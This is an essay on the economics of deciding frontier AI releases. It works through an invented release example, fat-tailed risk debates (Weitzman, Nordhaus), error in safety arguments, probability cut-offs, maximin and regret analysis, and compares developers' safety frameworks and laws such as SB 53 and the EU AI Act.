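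The same calculation should include the harm the research might do. Suppose the research also has a 1-in-20 chance of speeding up dangerous capabilities, and that this would add 10 in 100,000 to the chance of disaster. The expected reduction in risk then falls by half, and the cost rises to $6 million per death prevented.

Nobody can estimate these reductions precisely, but ranking projects takes less information than setting the total budget. If each project removes some share of the same risk, their ranking doesn't depend on how large the risk is, just as the Pentagon's analysts could compare weapons without knowing the chance of war. This doesn't work when projects address different dangers, such as engineered viruses and loss of control, because the funder has to judge how likely each danger is.

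### What funders and companies spend

Philanthropists gave roughly $550 million to AI safety in 2025 and will give about $1.8 billion in 2026, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of the field's main donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for about $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. Many of the entries are best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another.

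The 2026 total includes an estimated $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns part of OpenAI. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion in 2026, but this also covers health, jobs and community programmes. In 2024 it gave away only $7.6 million for all purposes.

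The companies' own spending is harder to establish. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports an estimate by the research firm Glass.ai that 373 people work full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is a little over 3 percent of their more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai based the estimate on LinkedIn profiles and other public sources. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said it was too low but did not give their own figures.

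Computing use suggests a larger effort. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that Anthropic devotes between 6 and 12 percent of its computing resources to safety monitoring, depending on the task. OpenAI says its new monitoring requires about 20 percent extra computing, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. These figures cover monitoring of models the companies already run, and part of that work protects the companies from ordinary accidents. They exclude research on controlling more powerful systems.

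The philanthropic total for 2026 is about 0.006 percent of US GDP. Jones's minimum of 1 percent is more than 170 times as much, and total spending would still fall far short of it if the companies spent ten times what the donors do. The current $1.8 billion is also easy to justify, because the break-even calculation above implies that it is worth spending if it cuts the chance of extinction by about 1 in 1.9 million.

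Much more money may be coming, but Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that it depends on AI companies listing their shares. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, modelled what would happen if the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders could sell shares from 2028. In the main scenario, yearly funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, but the field can use only $0.92 billion of it responsibly. The unspent money reaches about $20 billion by 2032, and the field cannot absorb a full year's funding until 2033.

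This scenario is not a forecast, and it already looks too low for the near term. Donors expect to give more in 2026 than the field spends in 2028 in the model, although the model defines AI safety more narrowly. The shortage in the model is still a serious problem for a budget like Jones's, which allows a country to spend a large share of GDP from the first year. If trained researchers and good projects are scarce, extra money will mostly raise salaries or pay for weaker work. Funders would then do better to spend some of it on training people and starting organisations, and save the rest until there is more useful work to fund.

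## Handling very unlikely and very large losses

So far, the invented company has counted only a disaster that kills a million people. Extinction is far less likely, but it can overturn the whole calculation. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion, so the added extinction risk that cancels option A's entire benefit is

$20 billion ÷ $80 quadrillion = 1 in 4 million.

An even smaller risk can change the choice between options. Before counting extinction risk, option A is worth $7.2 billion more than option B, and B carries a fifth of A's risk. If B's extinction risk is also a fifth of A's, B becomes the better option once A adds more than about a 1 in 9 million chance of extinction.

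No current method can measure a probability that small. Ruling out a risk above 1 in 4 million with 95 percent confidence would take about 12 million similar releases without an extinction. The company can still multiply an estimated probability by the size of the loss, but its decision then depends on a guess.

### The dismal theorem

The problem gets worse if losses have a fat tail, which means that extreme outcomes stay likely enough to dominate the average. A $1 billion loss with a 1-in-100 chance adds $10 million to the expected loss. If each tenfold increase in the size of the loss makes it 20 times less likely, the larger losses add $5 million, $2.5 million and so on, and the total never exceeds $20 million. If each tenfold increase makes it only five times less likely, the larger losses add $20 million, $40 million and so on, and the total has no limit.

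Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that fat tails are hard to avoid when people have little experience of a danger. He called his result the dismal theorem. His main subject was global warming, but he listed "runaway computer systems" among the comparable threats.

Weitzman's argument starts from the curvature of utility, which makes an extra dollar worth more to someone who consumes less. If the curvature parameter γ is 2, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level. Weitzman measured the cost of an uncertain future by the average value of an extra dollar in it, which is high if people might become very poor.

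If analysts know how widely outcomes spread around the middle, and the outcomes follow a bell curve, extreme falls in consumption are so rare that the average is finite. But analysts have to estimate the spread from limited observations, and the true spread may be much wider than these suggest. Averaging over all possible spreads produces a curve with fatter tails, known as Student's t. On the bell curve, a result at least five standard deviations below the middle has a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million. If analysts have estimated the spread from ten observations, the chance is about 1 in 3,700.

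Let y be the fall in the logarithm of consumption, and n the number of observations. For large falls,

likelihood of a fall of y is proportional to 1 ÷ yⁿ⁺¹

value of a dollar after that fall = e^(γy)

The value eventually grows faster than the likelihood shrinks, so their product rises without limit and the average is infinite. With more observations, the product starts to rise only at larger losses, but no finite number of observations prevents the rise. With γ = 2, the rise starts after consumption has fallen by more than 99 percent if there are ten observations, and by roughly three quarters if there are two. The theorem is therefore most troubling for dangers with almost no track record, such as loss of control over AI.

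Weitzman thought the theorem was a reason for more caution about greenhouse gases, but admitted that he did not know how much more. He did not conclude that society should spend everything it has on prevention.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, another economist of climate change, accepted that analysts should choose their probability distributions with care. But Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, found that the theorem's conditions are limited and leave out many kinds of uncertainty. A later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), explains the conditions with a simpler model. In that model, the likelihood of a very low level of consumption, c, is proportional to cᵏ, and a smaller k means a fatter tail. The average value of a dollar is infinite only if the tail is fat enough for the curvature:

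γ > 1 + k

To estimate k, Nordhaus examined 6,543 overlapping ten-year periods in 188 countries since 1950. Liberia had the worst decline, losing 89 percent of its output per person during its wars. The estimate of k was about 4.2 for all the disasters and 2.4 for the most extreme ones. Even the lower figure would require a curvature above 3.4, which is higher than in most of the AI models. This is weak evidence about a worldwide catastrophe, though, because each of these countries could still trade with others and get their help.

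Nordhaus also objected to treating the loss of all consumption as infinitely bad. Under that assumption, a society would have to pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid however small the chance of impact, even 1 in 10²⁰. Real societies accept some tiny risks when removing them would be ruinous.

His other objection matters more for a release decision. The theorem describes how bad the future might be but doesn't compare policies. If no policy could stop the largest asteroids, they might make the expected loss enormous without affecting what anyone should do. Likewise, the choice between options A, B and C depends only on the part of the extinction risk that differs between them, and nobody has shown whether that part has a fat tail.

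### Putting a limit on the loss

Weitzman had already proposed a way to keep the average finite. He set a minimum level of consumption, which he derived from the amount society would pay to reduce the chance of its own destruction. This is a kind of value of a statistical life for a whole civilisation. If λ is that value as a multiple of consumption, q is the chance of destruction and γ is 2, the share of consumption worth giving up to remove the risk is

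λq ÷ (1 + λq).

Weitzman gives the 83 percent in the next table as an example, and the other figures follow from the same formula.

| Value of civilisation, as a multiple of consumption | Worth paying to remove a 1-in-200 risk | Worth paying to remove a 1-in-4-million risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 0.0025% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 0.025% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 0.25% |

If the loss has a limit, a tiny risk justifies only a small payment to avoid it. But a tenfold change in the limit changes that payment tenfold, and Weitzman doubted that anyone could estimate the limit more accurately than to within a factor of ten.

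The invented release has the same weakness. Its loss is capped at $80 quadrillion, which keeps the expected loss finite, but the company still has to decide how much the future of humanity is worth. At $10 million per life, an extinction risk of 1 in 4 million cancels option A's benefit. With Chevalier's value of $0.75 million per life, that risk would be 1 in 300,000. If the company kept the $10 million value but also counted 100 future generations as large as today's population, the risk would be about 1 in 400 million.

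### When the analysis itself is wrong

A very low estimate can also be wrong because the analysis behind it contains a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report only gives the chance of disaster if its own argument is sound. The full chance is

(chance if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed).

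For option A, the company estimated a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster. If there is a 1 percent chance that its analysis is wrong, and the true risk would then be 1 in 100, the full chance is

(0.0001 × 0.99) + (0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0002, or 2 in 10,000.

The possible mistake doubles the risk, raising the expected loss from $1 billion to $2 billion. If the same mistake could affect all three options, it adds roughly $1 billion to each expected loss, so A is still the best option. The effect on an extinction estimate is much larger. To keep the added extinction risk below 1 in 4 million, the company would have to believe that the chance of extinction was below 1 in 40,000 even if its analysis was wrong.

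A 1 percent chance of error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospitals get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. In the economics of AI, Houlden's calculation of the best pause contained a coding error, and Jones's equation for the safety budget counted one year of costs instead of ten.

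Even when the arithmetic is correct, the model may leave out something important, or the scientific theory behind it may be wrong. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15. They understood the theory and knew that the stakes were high, but their model had neglected a reaction involving one form of lithium.

### The collider safety reviews

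Physicists faced this problem when critics asked whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth. One fear was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. Reviewers pointed out that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the Moon or the visible stars. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

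That analysis needed about 30 steps. If each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake was 0.3 percent, more than a million times the reported risk. The collider's operators had unknowingly relied on a flawed argument for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than the argument assumed. Even if such collisions destroyed most planets, anyone studying the question would have to live on one that had survived. After correcting for this, they put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year, so the mistake had not hidden a danger.

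People later feared that the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, might create a black hole. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰. Such a figure is almost useless as a measure of the real risk, because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind it is far greater.

Mangano's published analysis with Steven Giddings was more useful than that number because it gave three arguments for safety. They argued that black holes would decay quickly. If that was wrong, black holes that didn't decay would probably keep their electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger. If that was wrong too, either a black hole would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar black holes would already have destroyed stars that astronomers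 can still see.

Ord and colleagues thought this combination was much stronger than any single argument, but still asked for more work. For illustration, they supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. With 6.5 billion people alive, the risk of disaster would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety case had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 0.15 percent. They saw no basis for such confidence without further argument.

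However, the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed is also a guess, and it may be extremely small, because a mistake in a proof that something is safe doesn't make it dangerous. There is more reason to worry about a frontier model than a collider because some people will deliberately try to use the model to cause harm.

Ord and colleagues' remedies apply to both. Other researchers can repeat the calculations, a "red team" can try to show that the danger is real, and analysts can check whether their risk model correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents. A second safety argument helps most. If it also had a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the company's added risk from error would fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. As with safeguards, this works only if the two arguments don't share a weakness, such as relying on the same faulty test of the AI's abilities.

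### Ignoring tiny probabilities

A simpler response is to ignore any risk below a probability cut-off. This saves analysts from investigating every imaginable disaster, and it stops anyone from winning an argument just by inventing a larger one.

Nordhaus suggests a way to test whether it matters where we set the probability below which events are ignored. An official writing building codes might first plan for earthquakes with at least a 1-in-100 chance of happening each year, then include 1-in-1,000 earthquakes, then rarer ones. If the best code stops changing, the official can ignore earthquakes that are rarer still.

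The next table applies the test to the invented release. It adds an invented chance of extinction, 500 times smaller than the chance of the million-death disaster. For option A, the chance of extinction is 1 in 5 million.

| Smallest yearly chance that counts | Net benefit of A | Net benefit of B | Net benefit of C | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | $20 billion | $12 billion | $26 billion | C |
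| 1 in 5,000 | $20 billion | $12 billion | $16 billion | A |
| 1 in 100,000 | $19 billion | $11.8 billion | $16 billion | A |
| No cut-off | $3 billion | $8.6 billion | −$144 billion | B |

Each option comes out best under some cut-off, so a company that chooses the cut-off could also be choosing the result. Weitzman considered such cut-offs arbitrary and objected to setting a probability to exactly zero merely because it is small and imprecise.

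Analysts can also get around a cut-off by describing one risk as many smaller ones. Option C has a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster. If they divide this chance among 100 scenarios with different weapons and targets, each has a chance of about 1 in 100,000, and a cut-off of 1 in 10,000 would exclude them all. A cut-off should therefore apply to the total risk, preferably added up over many releases.

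"Pascal's mugging" is philosophers' name for the worry that, without a cut-off, a large enough imaginary disaster could be used to justify forbidding anything. Ord and colleagues answer it with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world, but nobody knows of any way that it could, and *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so. The two imaginary risks cancel out. Open weights are different because we know of a way they could cause harm, which is by helping someone make a biological weapon.

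*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the objection isn't relevant to AI because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are "very far from tiny". That is true of the surveys' estimates for AI as a whole, but the probability of disaster from a single release could still be tiny.

### Planning for the worst case

People who don't trust any of the probabilities can use maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in which one option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who has no idea how likely each outcome is should probably choose the second option.

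Maximin is less helpful for the invented release. Options A, B and C have the same worst outcome, so the rule ranks them equally, even though C is 50 times as risky as B. Keeping the model in-house ranks higher if it has a milder worst outcome. But if a thief or a rival could still cause the same disaster, all four options tie.

Keeping the model in-house could also lead to deaths. If a tenth of option A's $20 billion benefit came from preventing deaths, valued at $10 million each, releasing the model would prevent 200 deaths, twice the 100 it is expected to cause.

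Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, thinks maximin is usually a bad rule for regulators because it is likely to reduce people's well-being. His article *Maximin* (2020) describes four situations in which it can be attractive:

- The worst outcome is very bad and fairly likely.
- It is very unlikely, but so bad that its expected loss is still large.
- Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.
- The outcomes may have a fat tail.

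In the first two, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may recommend the same precautions, so regulators don't need a separate rule. The other two are harder when precautions are very expensive or would sacrifice large gains. Sunstein also notes that new technology can bring "miracles", very large benefits with a low or unknown probability. A regulator who looks only at the worst outcomes will overlook these benefits.

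The philosopher John Rawls set a stricter test: he thought maximin worked best when people can't estimate the probabilities, care little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. Gardiner used these conditions to defend a precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against a grave danger even when they can't say how likely it is. He added that the danger must be realistic.

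The condition that the forgone gains be unimportant is the hardest for AI to meet, because eliminating the worst cases would also mean losing what Sunstein calls "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". If the gains were unimportant, people would hardly need a special rule to avoid catastrophe. Sunstein also notes that two standard examples for precaution, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now look badly out of date.

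People often know a range for the probability even if they can't choose a number within it, and break-even analysis may then be enough. If experts agree that option A's chance of disaster is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 2,000, the whole range is below the break-even point with B, and the company can choose A without deciding on a number. If the range extends up to 1 in 500, the company needs another way to choose.

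### Robust decision making

Analysts use robust decision making to look for an option that does tolerably well across many possible futures. They often compare options by their regret, which is how much worse an option does in a given future than the best one available. They don't have to estimate how likely each future is.

The next table gives the net benefit of each invented option in five futures, leaving out extinction. The last row gives each option's largest regret.

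| Actual risk compared with the estimate | A | B | C | Keep in-house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | $19.9 billion | $12.0 billion | $25 billion | $0 |
| As estimated | $19 billion | $11.8 billion | $16 billion | $0 |
| 10 times | $10 billion | $10 billion | −$74 billion | $0 |
| 30 times | −$10 billion | $6 billion | −$274 billion | $0 |
| 100 times | −$80 billion | −$8 billion | −$974 billion | $0 |
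| Largest regret | $80 billion | $13 billion | $974 billion | $25 billion |

Option B has the smallest maximum regret. Its regret is largest if the risks turn out to be very low, because the company has then missed the extra benefits of open weights. Choosing B instead of A costs $7.2 billion if the original estimates are right, but it protects against those estimates being badly wrong.

The result depends on which futures the analyst includes. If the risks could be at most ten times the estimates, A's largest regret is $5.1 billion and A is the better choice. B becomes the better choice if the analyst includes risks more than about 26 times the estimates. The earlier example of the skilled attackers showed that errors this large are possible. But an analyst could rule out almost any release by adding a bad enough future, so the analyst still has to judge probabilities when deciding which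 futures are plausible.

Existing standards for managing AI risk give little guidance on that choice. Most predate frontier models and cover narrower systems, as Ziosi and colleagues observe. A company using this method should at least publish its list of futures, so outsiders can add any it left out.

### Several catastrophes at once

Even a perfect analysis of one catastrophe can lead to the wrong budget if society faces several. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) gives an example with two disasters that will both happen unless society prevents them. Each would halve future consumption, and preventing either one would cost 35 percent of present and future consumption.

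If only one of the disasters existed, people would give up to 33 percent of consumption to prevent it. When there are two, they would give up to 40 percent to prevent one of them, because the other would leave them poorer and make their remaining consumption more valuable. Each project costs 35 percent of consumption, so each passes a cost-benefit test when evaluated separately.

But society should pay for only one. People would give up 60 percent to prevent both disasters, not 80 percent. After they have given up 40 percent for the first, the most they would pay for the second is a third of what remains:

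(60 − 40) ÷ (100 − 40) = 33%

That is less than the 35 percent it costs. The first project has made people poorer, so further sacrifices hurt more.

In their full model, Martin and Pindyck summarise the rule as "benefits add, costs multiply". They measure both in welfare instead of dollars. If society is already preventing some catastrophes, another is worth preventing only when

its benefit ÷ its cost > 1 + the benefits of the projects already chosen.

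Martin and Pindyck tried the rule on rough figures for seven catastrophes: a mega-virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Preventing any one of them passes a cost-benefit test when considered alone. With a curvature of 2, society should prevent all but climate change and earthquakes. Preventing climate change would bring benefits of about 1.2 times its cost, but undertaking the other five projects raises the required ratio to about 1.45. With a curvature of 4, society should prevent climate change but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. They call many of the inputs speculative, so these results are not a guide to real spending.

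Dealing with the worst catastrophe first can also be a mistake. In another of their examples, a government that could prevent only one of three catastrophes should prevent the first, but the best plan overall is to prevent the second and third and accept the first. A government therefore has to compare combinations of projects.

Many small risks can together create the same problem. Suppose society faces many independent catastrophes, and preventing each one is worth 2 percent of consumption and costs 1.5 percent. Society should prevent about 17 of them if the curvature is 2, but only about 6 if it is 4.

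The hypothetical release is too small for this to matter, because $20 billion is a tiny share of world consumption, but a safety budget of 8 percent of GDP, the corrected result of Jones's model for a 5 percent extinction risk, is large enough. A country already spending heavily to prevent pandemics and nuclear war would have to set a higher hurdle for AI safety than the one in Jones's model. But if those dangers remained, they could make preventing an AI catastrophe more valuable.

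The projects may also overlap. Safeguards that stop an AI model from helping to design viruses also reduce the risk of bioterrorism, and Martin and Pindyck's method lets analysts treat such related dangers as a single catastrophe. A government with separate budgets for AI safety and biosecurity could pay twice for the same protection, or reject a safeguard that would be worth funding if the two budgets shared the cost.

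## Turning the estimate into a release rule

A company that has estimated the benefits and risks of a release still needs a rule for deciding whether the result is good enough. It should choose the rule before it has the estimates, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick whichever rule permits the launch it wanted.

### Four kinds of rule

So far, the company in the invented example has looked for the option with the highest net benefit. Leaving extinction aside, that is option A, general release, which is worth $19 billion. This rule uses everything the analyst has valued, but it allows any risk if the benefit is large enough, and a mistake in one input can change the choice.

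A numerical risk limit does not account for benefits. Suppose the company may add no more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people. Option A would add ten times that much, option B twice and option C 100 times, so the limit forbids all three. The company still has to estimate the added probability to know whether it complies. In the earlier simulation of option A, the plausible range ran from just below the limit to far above it, so nobody could be sure whether the release would comply.

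A capability limit replaces the probability of catastrophe with something a developer can test, such as whether a model can help an amateur make a known biological weapon. A model that crosses the limit needs stronger safeguards before release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found capability limits in nine of twelve developers' policies.

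An analyst can derive a capability limit from a risk limit by working backwards through the risk model. With ten attempts a year and safeguards that stop 90 percent of the model's help, the release meets the limit only if

10 × 0.1 × (help per attempt without safeguards) ≤ 1/100,000.

The model can therefore add at most 1 in 100,000 to each attempt's chance of success before safeguards. The invented model adds 10 in 100,000, so its safeguards would have to stop 99 percent. The calculation also depends on the number of attackers. If attempts doubled to twenty a year, a developer could stay within the same capability limit and still create twice the risk.

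The fourth rule is to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". A company must adopt every available safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The rule can therefore require a measure that costs several times what it is worth, even though that measure would fail a cost-benefit analysis.

### How older industries combine limits with costs

Nuclear regulation combines a risk limit with a cost test. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis, proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 10,000. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) explain in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that he chose this figure because people normally accept such risks in everyday life. He also proposed a much lower design target, about a hundredth of the smallest risk everyone faces from natural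 hazards.

The British nuclear limits in the first section also have two levels, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and the "reasonably practicable" rule applies between them. Cost therefore matters only after the plant has met the upper limit.

If a regulator applied those two figures to the yearly chance of a million-death disaster, it would forbid option C. Options A and B would both fall in the middle band, A at the very top and B lower down, so the company would have to look for further safety measures. It could buy the stronger safeguards from the safety-budget example, where each extra percentage point is worth $100 million, the first costs $20 million, and each one after that costs twice as much as the one before.

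Under cost-benefit analysis, the company would buy three points. If a cost is "grossly disproportionate" only when it exceeds three times the benefit, the company must buy four. If the threshold is ten times, it must buy six for $1.26 billion, which cuts expected deaths from 100 to 40.

The six months of vetted access in option B are also a safety measure. They cost $8 billion in lost benefits and prevent 80 expected deaths, worth $0.8 billion, so the cost is exactly ten times the benefit. But if the company has already bought the six extra points, vetted access prevents only 32 deaths and costs 25 times its benefit, so the company would be free to skip it. A regulator therefore has to decide what "grossly" means and make sure companies consider the cheap measures first.

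Industrial engineers also use limits to set requirements for individual safety systems. They divide the risk without protection by the risk they will tolerate. For the invented model and a limit of 1 in 100,000, this gives

1/1,000 ÷ 1/100,000 = 100,

so the protection may fail at most once in 100 times. Engineers grade such systems by safety integrity level. Khlaaf and Myers West give the range for each level, from a 10- to 100-fold reduction in risk at level 1 to a 10,000- to 100,000-fold reduction at level 4. Option A's safeguards let through a tenth of the model's help, which would put them at the very bottom of level 1.

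A limit also has to specify whether it covers individual risk, which is one person's yearly chance of death, or societal risk, which is the chance of an event that kills many people. Option A's 100 expected deaths, spread over 8 billion people, give each person a risk of 1 in 80 million. Even option C adds only 1 in 8 million, well below the level that British regulators consider broadly acceptable. A limit on individual risk would therefore permit all three options, including a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a million deaths, so a limit for AI disasters has to cover societal risk.

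### The price of a limit

Blocking option A to satisfy the limit of 1 in 100,000 gives up $20 billion to avoid 100 expected deaths:

$20 billion ÷ 100 = $200 million per life.

That is 20 times the usual value of a statistical life. The same calculation gives $600 million per life for B and $26 million for C. Someone who supports the limit has to explain why preventing one of these deaths is worth so much more than preventing a death on the road.

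A limit seldom forces a company to give up a product altogether, because the company can make the model safer until it complies. Under option A, raising the share of help that the safeguards stop from 90 to 99 percent would cost about $10.2 billion. Starting with vetted access and improving the safeguards to 95 percent would cost $620 million. If vetted access still removes four fifths of what the safeguards let through, the added risk falls to exactly 1 in 100,000.

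The next table compares the rules on this basis, using option A as first planned for the baseline. Each cost includes lost benefits and extra safeguards.

| Rule | What the company does | Cost compared with A | Expected deaths | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest net benefit | General release, safeguards stop 93% | $0.14 billion | 70 | $4.7 million |
| Reasonably practicable, up to ten times the benefit | General release, safeguards stop 96% | $1.26 billion | 40 | $21 million |
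| Limit of 1 in 100,000, with improvements | Vetted access first, safeguards stop 95% | $8.6 billion | 10 | $96 million |
| Limit of 1 in 100,000, no improvements possible | Keeps the model in-house | $20 billion | 0 | $200 million |

Being able to improve the model halves the cost of the limit to $96 million per life saved, which is still high. A defender of the limit might accept that cost because the estimate of 100 deaths could be much too low. If the true risk were 20 times the estimate, blocking A would cost only $10 million per life saved, and the error in the earlier example of the skilled attackers was even larger. A disaster that kills a million people at once would also do damage that a count of deaths leaves out, such as the collapse of hospitals and public order. The table also leaves out extinction, and even a tiny probability of it could cancel A's whole benefit.

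A defender of a risk limit may also distrust the people doing the calculation. A company that wants to launch can raise its estimate of the benefits until the release passes a cost-benefit test. A higher estimate of the benefits doesn't help the release pass a risk limit, although the company can still underestimate the risk.

The opposite objection is that a limit ignores benefits, so it can forbid models worth releasing and permit models that aren't. A limit of 1 in 100,000 forbids a model that adds 2 in 100,000, or 20 expected deaths, even if doctors could use it to save thousands of lives. A looser limit of 1 in 10,000 permits a model as risky as A that brings only $100 million in benefits, so society loses $900 million on average. Requiring models within the limit to pass a cost-benefit test as well corrects the second mistake. Correcting the first requires either a higher limit or an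 exception for unusually valuable models, which every developer will think its own model qualifies for.

### What developers' policies contain

The leading developers use capability limits and describe in words, not numbers, how much risk may remain. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets legal requirements, forbids deployment if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also requires safeguards to bring the risk to an "acceptable level", and acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Neither company defines "acceptable" as a probability.

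OpenAI's document uses the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage to define which harms it covers, not to limit how probable those harms may be. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic" for much larger events, such as existential threats, so the same probability limit would mean different things at the two companies.

OpenAI's Astra model shows how a capability limit works in practice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, because it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. Reaching the limit led to stronger safeguards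 rather than a ban. In August, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework. Much of it dated back to 2023, and OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing its thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

Small changes in wording can move a capability limit. According to METR, Meta's 2025 policy set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model that greatly helped attackers could stay below that threshold if they could get the same help elsewhere. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced that policy in April 2026, uses the test of whether the model would "substantially contribute", which covers more models.

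Anthropic comes closest to a cost-benefit test. The current version of its policy, in force since July 8, 2026, aims to ensure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits justify the risks and why. The policy doesn't require the company to quantify the benefits or the risks. Google mentions benefits mainly when discussing open weights, which it may release if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. It also wants safeguards to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". Meta has described its framework as one that "takes into account the benefits" of its technology, according to *Meta Frontier AI Framework* (2026), a record from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' policies.

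Developers now consider their rivals' conduct when making these decisions. Google reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the marginal risk of its own release is probably low. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy defined the safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable at each level of capability, and included a promise to pause that the company dropped in February 2026. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the cautious developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

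Anthropic replaced the old promise with conditional ones. They apply to models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that the risk is contained. The promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

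These conditions leave out the most likely situation, a close race in which some competitors are careless. In that case, Anthropic may go ahead based on marginal risk, but it has to publish how it compares with competitors and what benefits it expects. If marginal risk is a major reason for the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. That would reveal the losses in the earlier two-company example without preventing them.

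Reviewers have found the policies too vague to hold companies to. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers on 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median total was 18 percent, and every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. A company that doesn't state a tolerance still sets one when it decides which safeguards are enough, but outsiders can't see what it is. The scores cover the 2025 policies, not Anthropic's or Meta's rewrites, and they measure what companies had written down rather than what they did.

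### What the law requires

Legislators have mostly told developers to set their own limits. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. According to the text METR reproduces, the framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. This provision doesn't set a maximum probability of disaster or require developers to weigh a model's benefits against its risks.

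A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The invented company would earn about $2 billion from option A, or 2,000 times the maximum fine for a single violation. The law may also discourage specific promises, because a numerical limit is easier to violate than a promise to keep risk "acceptable". GovAI notes that New York's RAISE Act draws on the same company frameworks.

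The EU's AI Act places obligations on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. The code requires them to define measurable levels of risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one level higher than the model has reached. Developers choose where to set these levels, and the code's rule on them contains no common number or cost-benefit test.

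Nobody outside the US government can tell what rule officials apply in their voluntary review of new models. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that a security review is reasonable but objects that the government has published no criteria for which models the review covers or when it can be extended, and has not published how a developer can appeal. About 100 organisations had early access to models by August, also without published criteria.

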